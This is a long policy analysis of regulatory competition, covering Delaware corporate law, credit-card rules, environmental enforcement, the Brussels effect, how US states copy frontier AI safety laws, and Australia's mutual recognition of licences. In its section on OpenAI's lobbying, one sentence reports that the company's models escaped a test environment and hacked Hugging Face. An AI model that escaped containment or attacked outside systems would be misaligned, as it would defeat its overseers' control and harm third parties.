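Ahdieh (2012) traces the modern debate to two law professors. William Cary argued in 1974 that states had joined a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders from managers. Delaware relied on revenue from charters, and managers had a large say in where a company incorporated, so Delaware wrote its law to please them. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition gives shareholders what they want. If a state let managers enrich themselves, investors would pay less for shares in its companies, and managers would have a reason to incorporate in a state that protected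 shareholders better.

Studies of share values give Winter only limited support. Robert Daines's *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* (2001) found that Delaware companies had a higher market value, relative to the cost of replacing their assets, than similar companies elsewhere between 1981 and 1996. Guhan Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (2004) found that the advantage existed only for small companies in the early 1990s and had vanished after 1996. Both studies compared companies that had chosen where to incorporate, so any difference in value might come from the type of company that chooses Delaware rather than from Delaware law.

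States also compete less for charters than either side of the debate assumed. About half of public companies are chartered outside Delaware, and the great majority of those stayed in the state where they have their headquarters. Romano, a Yale law professor, notes that other federal systems have no equivalent of Delaware. Companies evidently care about more than lax rules. They also value familiar law and experienced judges, which the three-state model leaves out.

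Delaware does respond when companies leave, though. Tesla moved its charter to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and other companies left or threatened to. In March 2025, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling shareholders. Supporters of the change said it restored predictability, but states in a race to the bottom would also make concessions when companies threatened to leave.

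Winter's argument would be weak for frontier AI even if it were right about corporate charters. Investors can pay less for shares if the law protects them badly. But the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, so the developer would get no advance warning from a falling price.

### Credit cards after Marquette

Credit cards match the home-state prediction much more closely. In the 1970s, Minnesota limited card interest to 12 percent, while Nebraska allowed 18 percent on balances below $1,000. A bank in Omaha was charging Minnesota customers the Nebraska rate, and a Minneapolis bank sued. In *Marquette National Bank v. First of Omaha Service Corporation* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a national bank may charge customers in any state the rate allowed in its home state.

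A bank now needed only one lenient state, and two states soon competed to be that state. South Dakota removed its interest limits in 1980 and invited in Citibank, which was losing money on its card business because its borrowing costs had risen sharply while New York capped the rates it could charge. Citibank moved its card operations to Sioux Falls. Delaware followed in 1981 with the Financial Center Development Act, which lifted limits on interest and fees and taxed the largest bank profits at lower rates. In return, out-of-state banks had to employ at least 100 people there. Other states, including New York, then loosened their limits.

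South Dakota had fewer than 700,000 people, but its law now governed the interest on cards held across the country. The Minnesota legislature could have kept its interest limit for Minnesota banks, but that would only have put them at a disadvantage.

It is less clear that borrowers lost out. Lawrence Ausubel's *The Failure of Competition in the Credit Card Market* (1991) found that card rates stayed high during the 1980s even as banks' borrowing costs fell. Diane Ellis (1998), writing for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, linked the end of the limits to more lending to risky borrowers and more personal bankruptcies. But Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango's *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003) found that many banks in the early 1980s treated state limits as a target and charged the maximum when competition would have produced a lower rate. By the end of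 the decade, a national market had made this tacit collusion harder to sustain. Marquette is therefore strong evidence that a home-state rule can defeat strict state laws, but weaker evidence that those laws were good.

### Competition over environmental enforcement

State agencies enforce much of federal environmental law, so states can compete by inspecting or punishing less even when the rules are the same everywhere. To detect a race to the bottom, researchers look for states that ease enforcement when their rivals are more lenient but don't tighten it when their rivals are stricter. A state that follows its rivals in both directions may just be copying them.

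*Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) compared states' enforcement of surface-mining rules with that of their regional competitors. States adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', as the race theory predicts. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) studied air, water and hazardous-waste enforcement from 1985 to 2000. It found that states clearly reacted to the states they competed with for investment, but not in the asymmetric way the theory predicts, according to the abstract quoted by Good Authority, a political science site. In a conference paper, Konisky also found that the states most exposed to competition were no more likely than others to behave as the theory predicts, although he found modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more.

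Konisky and Woods later collaborated on *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a study of 35 years of mining and air-pollution enforcement. They found robust evidence of the asymmetric pattern in both areas, and the pattern in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. Their study deserves more weight than the earlier ones because it covers a longer period and because Konisky had previously found little sign of a race. The findings also suggest that giving every state the same AI law would not stop competition if each state enforced it separately.

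Many states have passed "No More Stringent" laws, which stop their environmental agencies from going beyond federal requirements, so the federal minimum also becomes the maximum. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom*, compared when states adopted these laws and how broadly they wrote them, and found that economic competition between states helped drive their spread. A federal minimum standard for AI would allow states to set stricter rules but would not ensure that they did.

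Competition between states is a separate problem from harm that crosses their borders. Revesz considers such harm a "compelling" reason for federal regulation. A state that sends its pollution to its neighbors keeps the jobs and tax revenue but avoids some of the damage. *Downwind and Out*, a study of power plants, reports that major air polluters in the United States choose sites strategically so that more of their pollution crosses county and state borders.

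Badly designed federal rules can make this worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited pollution in the surrounding air, so a state could meet the federal standard by sending much of its pollution to other states. This gave states a reason to encourage taller smokestacks, which carried pollution farther away. According to Revesz, the United States had two stacks over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, 23 of them over 1,000 feet.

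### How one strict market can set the rule for others

Competition can also spread strict rules. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state whose car emission rules are the best-known case. California has a large market and tends to pass strict consumer and environmental laws. Companies that want to sell there must meet its standards, and meeting them everywhere is often cheaper than running two production lines.

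Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described a global version in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and restated its conditions in *Exporting Standards* (2014). A jurisdiction needs a large market, agencies able to enforce its rules, and a preference for strict rules. What it regulates must also be unable to move elsewhere. Consumers mostly stay where they are, but money can move to another financial center. The product or conduct must also be hard to vary from one market to another, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

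Two companies cannot merge in one place and stay separate in another, so General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell failed when the European Union blocked it in 2001, despite American approval. Companies can more easily vary their products and employment terms from place to place. Film distributors sell DVDs with different region codes, and an employer can pay different minimum wages in different countries.

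Market size matters as much as the model suggests. Bradford reports that European rules on recyclable car parts had little effect on US manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, but did affect Korean and Japanese companies with many customers there.

A company can end up with stricter obligations than any one regulator intended. Bradford describes this happening when two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point and the company cannot separate its markets. The state AI laws fit this description. In 2028, a large developer will have to meet New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, undergo the Illinois audit and comply with California's whistleblower protections, although no state has enacted exactly that combination.

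Companies that have already paid to comply may also want their competitors to do the same. Bradford calls the result a "de jure" Brussels effect, in which other governments adopt the strict rule as law. In the "de facto" version, companies follow the rule everywhere but other governments don't change their laws. The difference matters for oversight because a company that follows California's rule voluntarily in Ohio can stop without breaking Ohio law.

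### Why a joint rule can get stuck

States that agree on a common rule avoid both a race to lower standards and dependence on one large market, but they may then be unable to change the rule. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, studied this problem in West Germany and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. He described the Community's condition as "frustration without disintegration and resilience without progress".

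The trap arises when member governments take part directly in central decisions and must all agree. If they bargain for their own advantage instead of trying to solve the shared problem, each can block any change that would leave it worse off. They stay in the arrangement because each still prefers it to a breakup or to giving the center more power.

Suppose three states share a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents. One wants to shorten it to three days and another to seven, while the third is content with 15. A majority vote would produce seven days. If all three must agree, the deadline stays at 15, even if AI models become far more dangerous.

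Scharpf's main example was the Common Agricultural Policy, under which Europeans paid twice, through high food prices and through taxes that funded storing and disposing of surpluses. He also thought moving regulatory powers to the European level had mostly frustrated more ambitious national efforts on pollution and consumer protection. Similarly, a common AI rule that nobody can update would do more damage if it also stopped individual states from going further.

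Scharpf contrasts Germany, where state governments sit in one house of the federal legislature, with the United States, where voters elect both houses of Congress and the federal government can act without the states' consent. His theory therefore applies better to an agreement among states that needs unanimous consent for every amendment than to the deadlock in Congress over AI. One way for those states to avoid deadlock is to give up unanimity. Bradford notes that the European Union gained regulatory power as it moved more subjects to qualified majority voting, in which a large enough majority can outvote the rest.

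### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI meets several of the conditions under which competition between states raises standards, provided that states keep regulating sales. Customers will not leave a state because a chatbot is unavailable there, so a developer must either comply or give up that state's market. Even a medium-sized state is probably worth keeping. Illinois has a little under 4 percent of the US population, so a developer with $5 billion of US revenue, spread according to population, would earn nearly $200 million there. The annual audit would have to be very expensive to make leaving worthwhile.

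Many of the duties are also hard to divide by state. A developer trains one model and runs its risk assessment once. It could write a separate safety framework for each state, but this would save little, and any discrepancy between them would be embarrassing. An audit of the company's internal controls in Illinois covers the same controls that protect people in Ohio.

Companies can more easily vary a product's features from state to state. Google had a feature that matched users' selfies to paintings, but in 2018 it withheld the feature in Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data. An AI developer could similarly switch off an autonomous agent or a voice tool for users in one state. A state law that limits what a product can do is therefore less likely to have effects outside that state than one that requires a report or an audit.

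Withholding a feature also protects people less against catastrophic risks than against local ones. Illinois residents are safer if their state drives out a tool that mishandles their facial data, but if it drives out an AI model that can help plan a cyberattack, someone in Indiana can still use that model to attack a hospital in Chicago. In the three-state model, State C loses the product when the developer leaves but would still face much of the danger.

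A home-state rule would be especially risky for frontier AI. A state with 1 percent of the population would suffer roughly 1 percent of the harm from an incident spread evenly across the country, but it could keep all the license fees and many of the jobs that came with a lenient law. South Dakota had a similar incentive with credit cards, but a badly priced card mostly hurts the person who signed up for it, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the model.

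Only a few companies build frontier models, which could lower or raise standards. A state that wants to attract one of them has few others to choose from, so the company can bargain hard. California also has bargaining power, because it has a large market and many of the industry's engineers. A developer could not escape the three state laws by moving to Texas, but it could still threaten to move its jobs there, and a governor might give in.

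States are weakest at enforcement because the agencies that receive reports cannot inspect developers or test models themselves. Cooperation could help without making the laws the same. Revesz sees little reason for every state to repeat the scientific work of assessing a pollutant, and Oates wants the central government to support research and provide information to states. A federal laboratory could test a model once and share the results with every state, and each state could still decide what to require of the developer.

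## How states copy one another's laws

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement. This similarity came from copying. One legislature passes a law, sponsors in other states use it as a template, and companies and governors then press for amendments that bring any outlier closer to it. No agreement requires the three states to regulate in the same way, so each remains free to change its own law.

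Copying another state's law appeals to a legislator with a small staff because the text has already been through one round of lobbying and companies have worked out how to comply with it. Copying also makes the law harder to improve, since anyone who proposes a change has to explain why the version in force elsewhere is not enough.

### How New York's law came to resemble California's

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted a law it could have copied. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) compared the pending state bills that July. New York's bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on training models, and it still contained the ban on risky releases. Governor Hochul had until December 31 to negotiate changes, so events in California could still influence her.

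Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September, so Hochul could point to an enacted law from a larger state. New York governors often sign a bill once legislative leaders have agreed to amend it in the next session, and Hochul did this with RAISE in December. The replacement text of March 2026 shares most of its definitions with SB 53. It replaces the spending test with California's revenue test and drops the ban, but keeps New York's shorter reporting deadline.

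OpenAI pressed Hochul to match California's law rather than exceed it, according to Terms.Law (2026), a legal news site. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, explained this approach in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, calling governors "incredibly important" and saying that Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that an overly strict law would lose their states a share of the AI economy.

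If Lehane is right, his account is better evidence of a race to the bottom than a governor's veto alone, although a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his influence. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder engineers the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment.

Sponsors who depart from the template can also face opposition when they run for office. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees funded in part by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, RAISE's lead sponsor in the State Assembly. Politico reported that committees backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

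### Legislators and advocates who carry bills between states

State legislators draft bills with one another as well as taking drafts from companies. James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, has led an AI working group joined by lawmakers from more than forty states. Members used it to develop similar bills on AI systems that make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado enacted one in 2024, but the legislators had no way to coordinate governors' decisions. Connecticut's bill stalled that year when Governor Lamont threatened to veto it, and Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025.

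Advocacy groups also take bills from state to state. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a safety group, testified for Michigan's frontier bill, according to MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. The group later wrote to the legislators negotiating the Massachusetts bill.

Republican legislators have more reason to be cautious, because the White House opposes most state AI laws. Several signed a joint letter defending their right to legislate. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported growing tension between these legislators and the administration, and that the sponsor of a planned Ohio bill intended to ask the White House for its views once the text was ready.

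### OpenAI wants matching laws and Anthropic wants stricter ones

OpenAI wants large states to pass laws that "mirror one another" until they amount to a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The company calls this plan "reverse federalism", since the usual route is for Congress to set the standard. In August 2025, OpenAI had made a similar request to Governor Newsom, asking California to harmonize its rules with national and emerging global standards (OpenAI, 2025).

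Lehane says every state law should share three elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that states adding much more would risk "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws that diverts money from safety work. He also thinks states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

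This standard has already risen once, when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill even though it added an audit requirement. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that has often fought the company, told Politico that he would have expected OpenAI to push for an Illinois law without audits. Forkast reported that OpenAI later endorsed several more California bills, including one on biological threats, after its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. So reverse federalism does not always mean copying the weakest law, at least when the company is under pressure.

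OpenAI gains predictability, because one set of documents would satisfy every state. The laws it favors also create little new liability for catastrophes. Calvin objects that the company worked to weaken both SB 53 and the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and that it got New York's law weakened. In supporting uniformity, OpenAI has often backed whichever text required less of it, with Illinois as the main exception.

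Anthropic has taken the opposite view of what should happen after the first law. According to Terms.Law, which draws on Politico's reporting from the summer of 2026, the company's theory is that each state exceeds the obligations of the last and so raises standards overall. Anthropic's endorsements fit that description. It backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and then a Massachusetts proposal that goes further than any of them.

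Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but said it would have preferred a federal law and did not want to wait for one. It also asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Nine months later, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. Cesar Fernandez, who runs the company's state lobbying, repeated this to WIRED and said Anthropic hoped to inspire a "race to the top". Even so, the company thinks only the federal government should be able to block a model's release.

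Stricter laws also suit Anthropic commercially. SB 53 mostly formalized practices that Anthropic said it already followed, so the law cost it little and kept rivals from saving money by dropping their own practices. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

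Start-ups escape the heaviest duties for now, but WIRED points out that well-funded rivals such as Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral could reach the revenue threshold fairly soon. Anthropic's draft federal bill is harder to explain, because by Hashim's account it was weaker than one already in Congress. A company that wanted only to raise standards would have little reason to offer a weaker bill, although Anthropic may have thought that a weaker bill could pass.

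### Massachusetts, Michigan and California's next bill

The two strategies conflicted directly in Massachusetts. On July 24, 2026, the state Senate passed a $575 million economic development package that included AI safety rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois, and to let outside evaluators assess how dangerous their models are at least once every 120 days.

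The Massachusetts Legislature's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would give evaluators access to a company's most capable frontier models. Evaluators would have to say whether they disagree with the company's own view of the risk, and publish a version of their report. They could therefore tell the public that a company's tests were poor, which goes beyond Illinois's compliance audit. But the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

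OpenAI and Google oppose the Massachusetts bill, while Anthropic, Encode and the Secure AI Project support it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart. He said that inconsistency between states "just means confusion". OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defend against cyberattacks.

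The warning about delay is weak, because the amendment schedules evaluations by calendar, and a company could release a model between evaluations without waiting for the next one. The complaint about confusion is also weak, because the Massachusetts evaluation would add to the Illinois audit without conflicting with it.

Illinois legislators had written much of the audit clause. Representative Cusack, a Massachusetts House member, borrowed even more openly in *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which takes its title, its definition of catastrophic risk and most of its wording from California's SB 53. It even calls parts of the text "subdivisions", as California statutes do, whereas the Massachusetts Senate's amendment uses "subsections".

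Cusack's amendment would have improved in some ways on the law it was based on. Unlike the three enacted laws, it would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have counted any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research as a large developer, even one with little revenue. But the amendment copied California's 15-day reporting deadline, although New York and Illinois had chosen 72 hours.

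The Massachusetts House passed its bill 148 to 2 on July 8 without any frontier AI rules, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers began trying to reconcile the two versions on July 30 and had not finished by December 3. If they don't agree by January 5, 2027, the bill fails. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, would still have to accept them.

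Michigan's bill is older and has moved less. Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced HB 4668 in June 2025, while New York's original bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision. A House committee approved it on September 11, 2025, but the House sent it to another committee a week later, according to LegiPlex (2025). LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025) still shows it in committee, with March 19, 2026 as its latest date. Unfinished bills expire when the legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026.

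| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Compared with Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Senate text | In negotiation with the House until January 5, 2027 | Above: adds outside evaluation of models at least every 120 days |
| Massachusetts House Amendment #166 | Not in the bill the House passed | Above on evaluation, which it requires every 180 days; below on the incident deadline |
| Michigan HB 4668 | In committee | Level on yearly audits; below on incidents, which developers would not have to report |
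| California Assure Act | Newly proposed | At least level on outside auditors; above on coverage |

California may now follow Illinois, the state that copied it. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, December 7, 2026) reports on the Assure Act, which would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the bill passes, California will have followed Illinois in requiring the audit that California legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025.

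Illinois also had a bill, SB 3444, that reused the template for the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. It defined a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, or by a computing cost above $100 million. Developers who met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would not be liable for critical harms unless they had caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the text on the Illinois General Assembly website.

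### What happened when states copied privacy laws

Lehane told Politico that he had modeled his plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018, but most states that passed one later copied Virginia's 2021 law. Reuters reported that year that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill. The bill also resembled one that had failed in Washington State, so a template can spread even if the state that first considered it never passes it.

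By the end of 2024, nineteen states had comprehensive consumer privacy laws. Virginia's law and its copies leave enforcement to the attorney general and do not let people sue over violations, which is the main reason privacy advocates considered them too favorable to the industry. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, graded all nineteen laws in early 2025. They failed nearly half, gave none an A and ranked California's highest. Most of the copies of Virginia's law did badly. Both groups favor private lawsuits and strict limits on data collection, so the grades measure how far the laws fall short of what advocates want, but they are still useful for comparing the states.

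The copied laws also got weaker before they got stronger. Utah in 2022 and Iowa in 2023 gave consumers weaker rights than Virginia had. In 2024, Maryland limited companies to collecting the data they reasonably need for the product a customer has requested. The Massachusetts House approved a similar limit in 2026, but the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills, according to GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026). An industry template can therefore keep standards low for several years without making them permanent.

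### What happened when states copied breach notification laws

In 2002, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Few other states followed until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. The company had no legal duty to warn people elsewhere, and it notified more than 100,000 of them only after an outcry that included other states' attorneys general. Many legislatures then copied California's law, and in 2018 Alabama became the last state to pass one.

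Later data breach notification laws were mostly stricter. California's original law covered details such as Social Security numbers and bank account numbers. The state later added medical information, passwords and biometric data, and many other states did the same. Florida set a 30-day deadline for notices in 2014, followed by Colorado in 2018 and New York in 2024. California, whose law these states had copied, then adopted the same deadline, which took effect in 2026.

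Other changes weakened the laws. Many states let a company stay silent if it decides that a breach is unlikely to harm anyone, an exception that California does not have. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by only about 6 percent. The duties became stricter over time, but that does not guarantee a large gain in safety.

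Breaches probably drove the difference between breach-notification laws and privacy laws. After each large breach, thousands of voters received letters, and legislators saw what the existing law had missed. People get no such letter when a company collects more data than it needs. Companies can also easily vary privacy rights by state. A website can offer a deletion button only to Californians, for example, so a strict state law does little for people elsewhere.

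Frontier AI laws share features with both privacy laws and breach-notice laws. Companies helped shape the template, as they did for privacy laws. But developers cannot easily vary an audit or a risk assessment by state, which should help a strict state's rule spread. Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to states ratcheting up these laws as they did breach-notice laws. Incident reports are confidential, so a legislator who wants to tighten the law will find it hard to point to an incident that shows the need.

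### Whether the AI laws have ratcheted upward

Requirements became somewhat stricter across the three enacted laws, but not at every step. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California but left out its whistleblower protections. Illinois then restored those protections and added an audit requirement. None of the three states has repealed a duty since its law took its final form. But three laws in less than a year are too few to establish a trend, and all three come from large states with Democratic governors. Michigan's bill, the best test of whether the template could pass with a Republican sponsor, has stalled.

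The duties that survived or came back give people more or earlier information about a developer. Legislators have not restored the provisions that would have let a state control what a developer does, such as New York's ban on risky releases or the shutdown requirement in California's vetoed bill. Even the Massachusetts Senate's text has no such provision. Newsom's proposal for an emergency power to shut AI down would be the first real exception.

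Coverage has worsened because the states copied the template's weakest part, its fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics had warned in 2024 that such a threshold could miss capable models trained more efficiently, as Phillips-Robins and Singer recount. Anthropic gave a similar warning when it endorsed SB 53. New York and Illinois adopted the threshold anyway, as did Cusack in Massachusetts.

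Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described fall below the copied number, so they fall outside all three states' definitions. Anthropic has since clarified that his figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

A state that had not copied the computing threshold might have covered developers that fall below it. Michigan's bill has no computing threshold and applies to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training, including at least $5 million on a single model. Anthropic would almost certainly be covered, however efficiently it trained its models. But a company would have to add up its costs to know whether it is covered, and outsiders would find those costs about as hard to check as computing power.

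The shared wording would make the threshold easier to fix, since one state could write a better definition and the others could copy it into the same place in their own laws. Each legislature would still have to pass its own amendment, and developers would have good reason to lobby against the first one.

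## Mutual recognition in Australia

Since 1992, Australian states and territories have used mutual recognition for most products and licensed jobs. A plumber or security guard licensed in one state can get a license in another without passing the second state's tests. By contrast, when states copy one another's laws, each still supervises companies itself.

Australia is a good test of the prediction that mutual recognition lets the most lenient state set the standard for everyone. It has used mutual recognition for more than thirty years, and about one in five Australian workers needs a license, according to the National Competition Council's *Review of Australia’s Mutual Recognition Schemes for Workers* (2026). The federal government requested this independent evaluation with the support of every state and territory treasurer.

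### How the 1992 Act works

Australia's constitution leaves most licensing to the states, so the federal parliament needed their help to create the scheme. Section 51(xxxvii) lets it legislate on matters that state parliaments hand over to it. The *Mutual Recognition (New South Wales) Act 1992* was one state's contribution to enabling a single law "applying uniformly throughout Australia" (NSW Legislation, 1992). The states kept the power to set their own standards but gave up most of their power to reject goods and workers that another state had approved.

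Under section 9 of the *Mutual Recognition Act 1992* (Federal Register of Legislation 1992), goods that may lawfully be sold in one state can be sold in another without meeting the second state's further requirements. This includes imported goods, so an importer could bring a product in through the state with the easiest rules.

For licensed occupations, the worker applies to the second state's regulator, shows the existing license and pays a fee. The worker can start immediately, while the regulator has a month to grant, postpone or refuse the new license. If the regulator makes no decision in that time, the worker generally gets the license automatically. The Act treats registration in the first state as "a sufficient ground of entitlement" to registration in the second, in the words that a trade body quotes in Master Electricians Australia's *High Court declares that Mutual Recognition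 Scheme means what it says…*

The main test is whether the two occupations are equivalent, meaning their licenses authorize "substantially the same" activities. Regulators compare what license holders may do, rather than what they had to learn or prove to get licensed. If the activities differ somewhat, the regulator can add conditions to the new license. In *Victorian Building Authority v Andriotis* (2019), the High Court confirmed that regulators should generally accept another state's decision and cannot routinely reassess a worker's qualifications or fitness.

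Ministers from two or more states can also declare in advance that particular licenses are equivalent, according to an outline of the scheme on the Federal Register of Legislation (2021). Regulators must then follow the declaration, even if they think the licenses no longer match.

A strict state keeps some protection. Some laws on goods, such as those on endangered species, are permanently exempt from the scheme. The Productivity Commission, the federal government's independent research body, concluded in *Review of mutual recognition* (2003) that many of these exemptions should remain, because mutual recognition would otherwise "erode justified regulatory differences". Local laws on how people use goods or do their work also still apply, so an electrician from Adelaide who works in Sydney must follow the safety rules of New South Wales.

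A state that thinks another state's licensing standard is too low can refer the standard to a council of ministers. In *Mutual recognition schemes* (2015), the Productivity Commission urged governments to make better use of this power where they had legitimate concerns, which suggests they had seldom used it.

### New Zealand and the 2021 automatic scheme

The Trans-Tasman Mutual Recognition Act 1997 extended the model to New Zealand. Like the domestic Act, it has one part for goods and another for occupations (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). Six groups of goods, including road vehicles, medicines and hazardous substances, had special exemptions while officials in both countries tried to reconcile their rules.

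These exemptions were supposed to give governments time to agree, but they let governments put off agreement. In 2003, the Productivity Commission called for more focused cooperation so that governments could end the exemptions. In 2015, it was still asking governments to remove those for road vehicles and hazardous substances, and the one for hazardous substances had become permanent.

A 2021 amendment created an automatic scheme within Australia, which lets a worker use a home-state license in another state without getting a second one. The second state may require the worker to notify its regulator first, but it cannot charge a fee. The home state is generally where the worker lives or mainly works, which makes it harder to pick a state for its easy licensing requirements.

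States can exempt an occupation from the automatic scheme for up to five years at a time if they see a significant risk to consumers, the environment, animal welfare, or people's health or safety. Workers in an exempt occupation can still use the 1992 scheme. Every state and territory has joined the automatic scheme except Queensland, which agreed in January 2026 to work toward joining.

Health workers have a third arrangement, a single national registration.

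| | 1992 scheme | 2021 automatic scheme | National health registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the worker does | Applies for a second license | Works on the home license, sometimes after notifying the second state | Registers once for the whole country |
| Which license counts | One from any state | Only one from the home state | The national registration |
| Whose entry standard applies | The first state's | The home state's | A national board's |
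| What a strict state can do | Add conditions if the licensed activities differ | Exempt the occupation for up to five years at a time | Negotiate a change to the national law |

### Following a license from Western Australia to Victoria

Building surveyors check that buildings comply with the construction code. According to the National Competition Council, Western Australia requires them to have an advanced diploma, while Victoria requires a postgraduate degree. Victorian surveyors also have more responsibility, because they issue building permits and can order builders to fix violations. In Western Australia, local councils do this.

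Suppose someone with only the diploma wants to work in Melbourne. Victoria has exempted building surveyors from the automatic scheme, so the surveyor gets a license in Western Australia and applies to Victoria under the 1992 Act. The surveyor can begin work while the application is pending. Victoria's regulator can limit the new license to activities that the first one covered, but it cannot require the degree.

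About 60 percent of Victoria's new building surveyor registrations in 2024–25 came through mutual recognition from Western Australia, more than double the number of local registrations. Some of these surveyors had probably trained and worked in Western Australia, but the state has less than half of Victoria's population, so ordinary migration is unlikely to explain the whole figure. The Housing Industry Association, a builders' group, told the Council that surveyors often get a license in Western Australia or Queensland before applying to a stricter state.

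This is jurisdiction hopping, and it largely confirms the prediction about lenient states. Victoria still has its degree requirement, but most new surveyors can avoid it. The state's exemption does little to prevent hopping because it blocks the automatic scheme, which accepts only a license from the worker's home state, but not the 1992 scheme, which accepts a license from anywhere.

Workers who get licensed in one jurisdiction to work in another are sometimes only saving money. About 24 percent of real estate agents in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which surrounds Canberra, work there on a New South Wales license. It costs A$549 a year, while the local one costs A$1,082. The territory's regulator loses revenue, but customers are no less safe if the two licenses require similar skills.

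### How workers get a broader license than they started with

Hopping can also let a worker do more than the first license allowed, which Australian regulators call "licence uplift". It happens when two states' licenses no longer match but an old ministerial declaration still treats them as equivalent.

Stefan Dimitrijevich had a Queensland license to supervise building sites but not to carry out building work. He applied for the ACT's highest class of builder's license, which normally requires a university-level qualification and much more experience. The ACT regulator refused, but a tribunal ruled that it had to grant the license because a ministerial declaration listed the two licenses as equivalent. New South Wales and South Australia tried to restrict his licenses in those states to a narrower range of work, but the tribunal did not allow it.

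A builder could then take the broader license back to the home state and ask for recognition there. The ACT government suspects that this happens, because only 8 percent of builders who obtained its license through mutual recognition later worked on building projects in the territory. The figure suggests that many builders wanted the license for some purpose other than building in the ACT. But the Council points out that many people commute across the ACT's borders, so the figure does not prove that the other 92 percent wanted an uplift.

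Uplift can happen when one state raises its standard and ministers fail to update the declaration, even if no state deliberately lowers its standards.

### What the reviews could measure

Official reviews have generally found that mutual recognition helps people work across state borders, but the size of the effect has been hard to measure. In 2003, the Productivity Commission called the schemes effective overall but said that data were limited. For its *Review of Mutual Recognition Schemes* (2009), it surveyed licensing authorities, compared wages across states and modeled the economic effects of greater labor mobility. It found that the schemes worked less well for occupations than for goods, partly because regulators worried that another state's inadequate standards could cause harm.

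The Productivity Commission surveyed licensing authorities again for its 2015 report. It still thought the schemes were generally working well, but warned that "shopping and hopping" could weaken regulators' trust in them.

The National Competition Council drew on 106 submissions, meetings with regulators, employers and unions, and data from state agencies. Those agencies reported 32,259 uses of the schemes in 2025, including 27,925 applications under the 1992 scheme and 4,334 notifications under the automatic one. The figures are incomplete because the ACT did not supply a count of notifications and some regulators could not separate the two schemes.

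The federal Treasury also used tax records to test whether the automatic scheme had made workers more mobile. It compared how often workers in eligible and ineligible occupations moved between states before and after 2021, and found no clear effect. But the records only show permanent moves, and workers who move permanently generally need a license from their new state. The test therefore missed most of the people the scheme was meant to help, such as an electrician who crosses the border for a two-week job.

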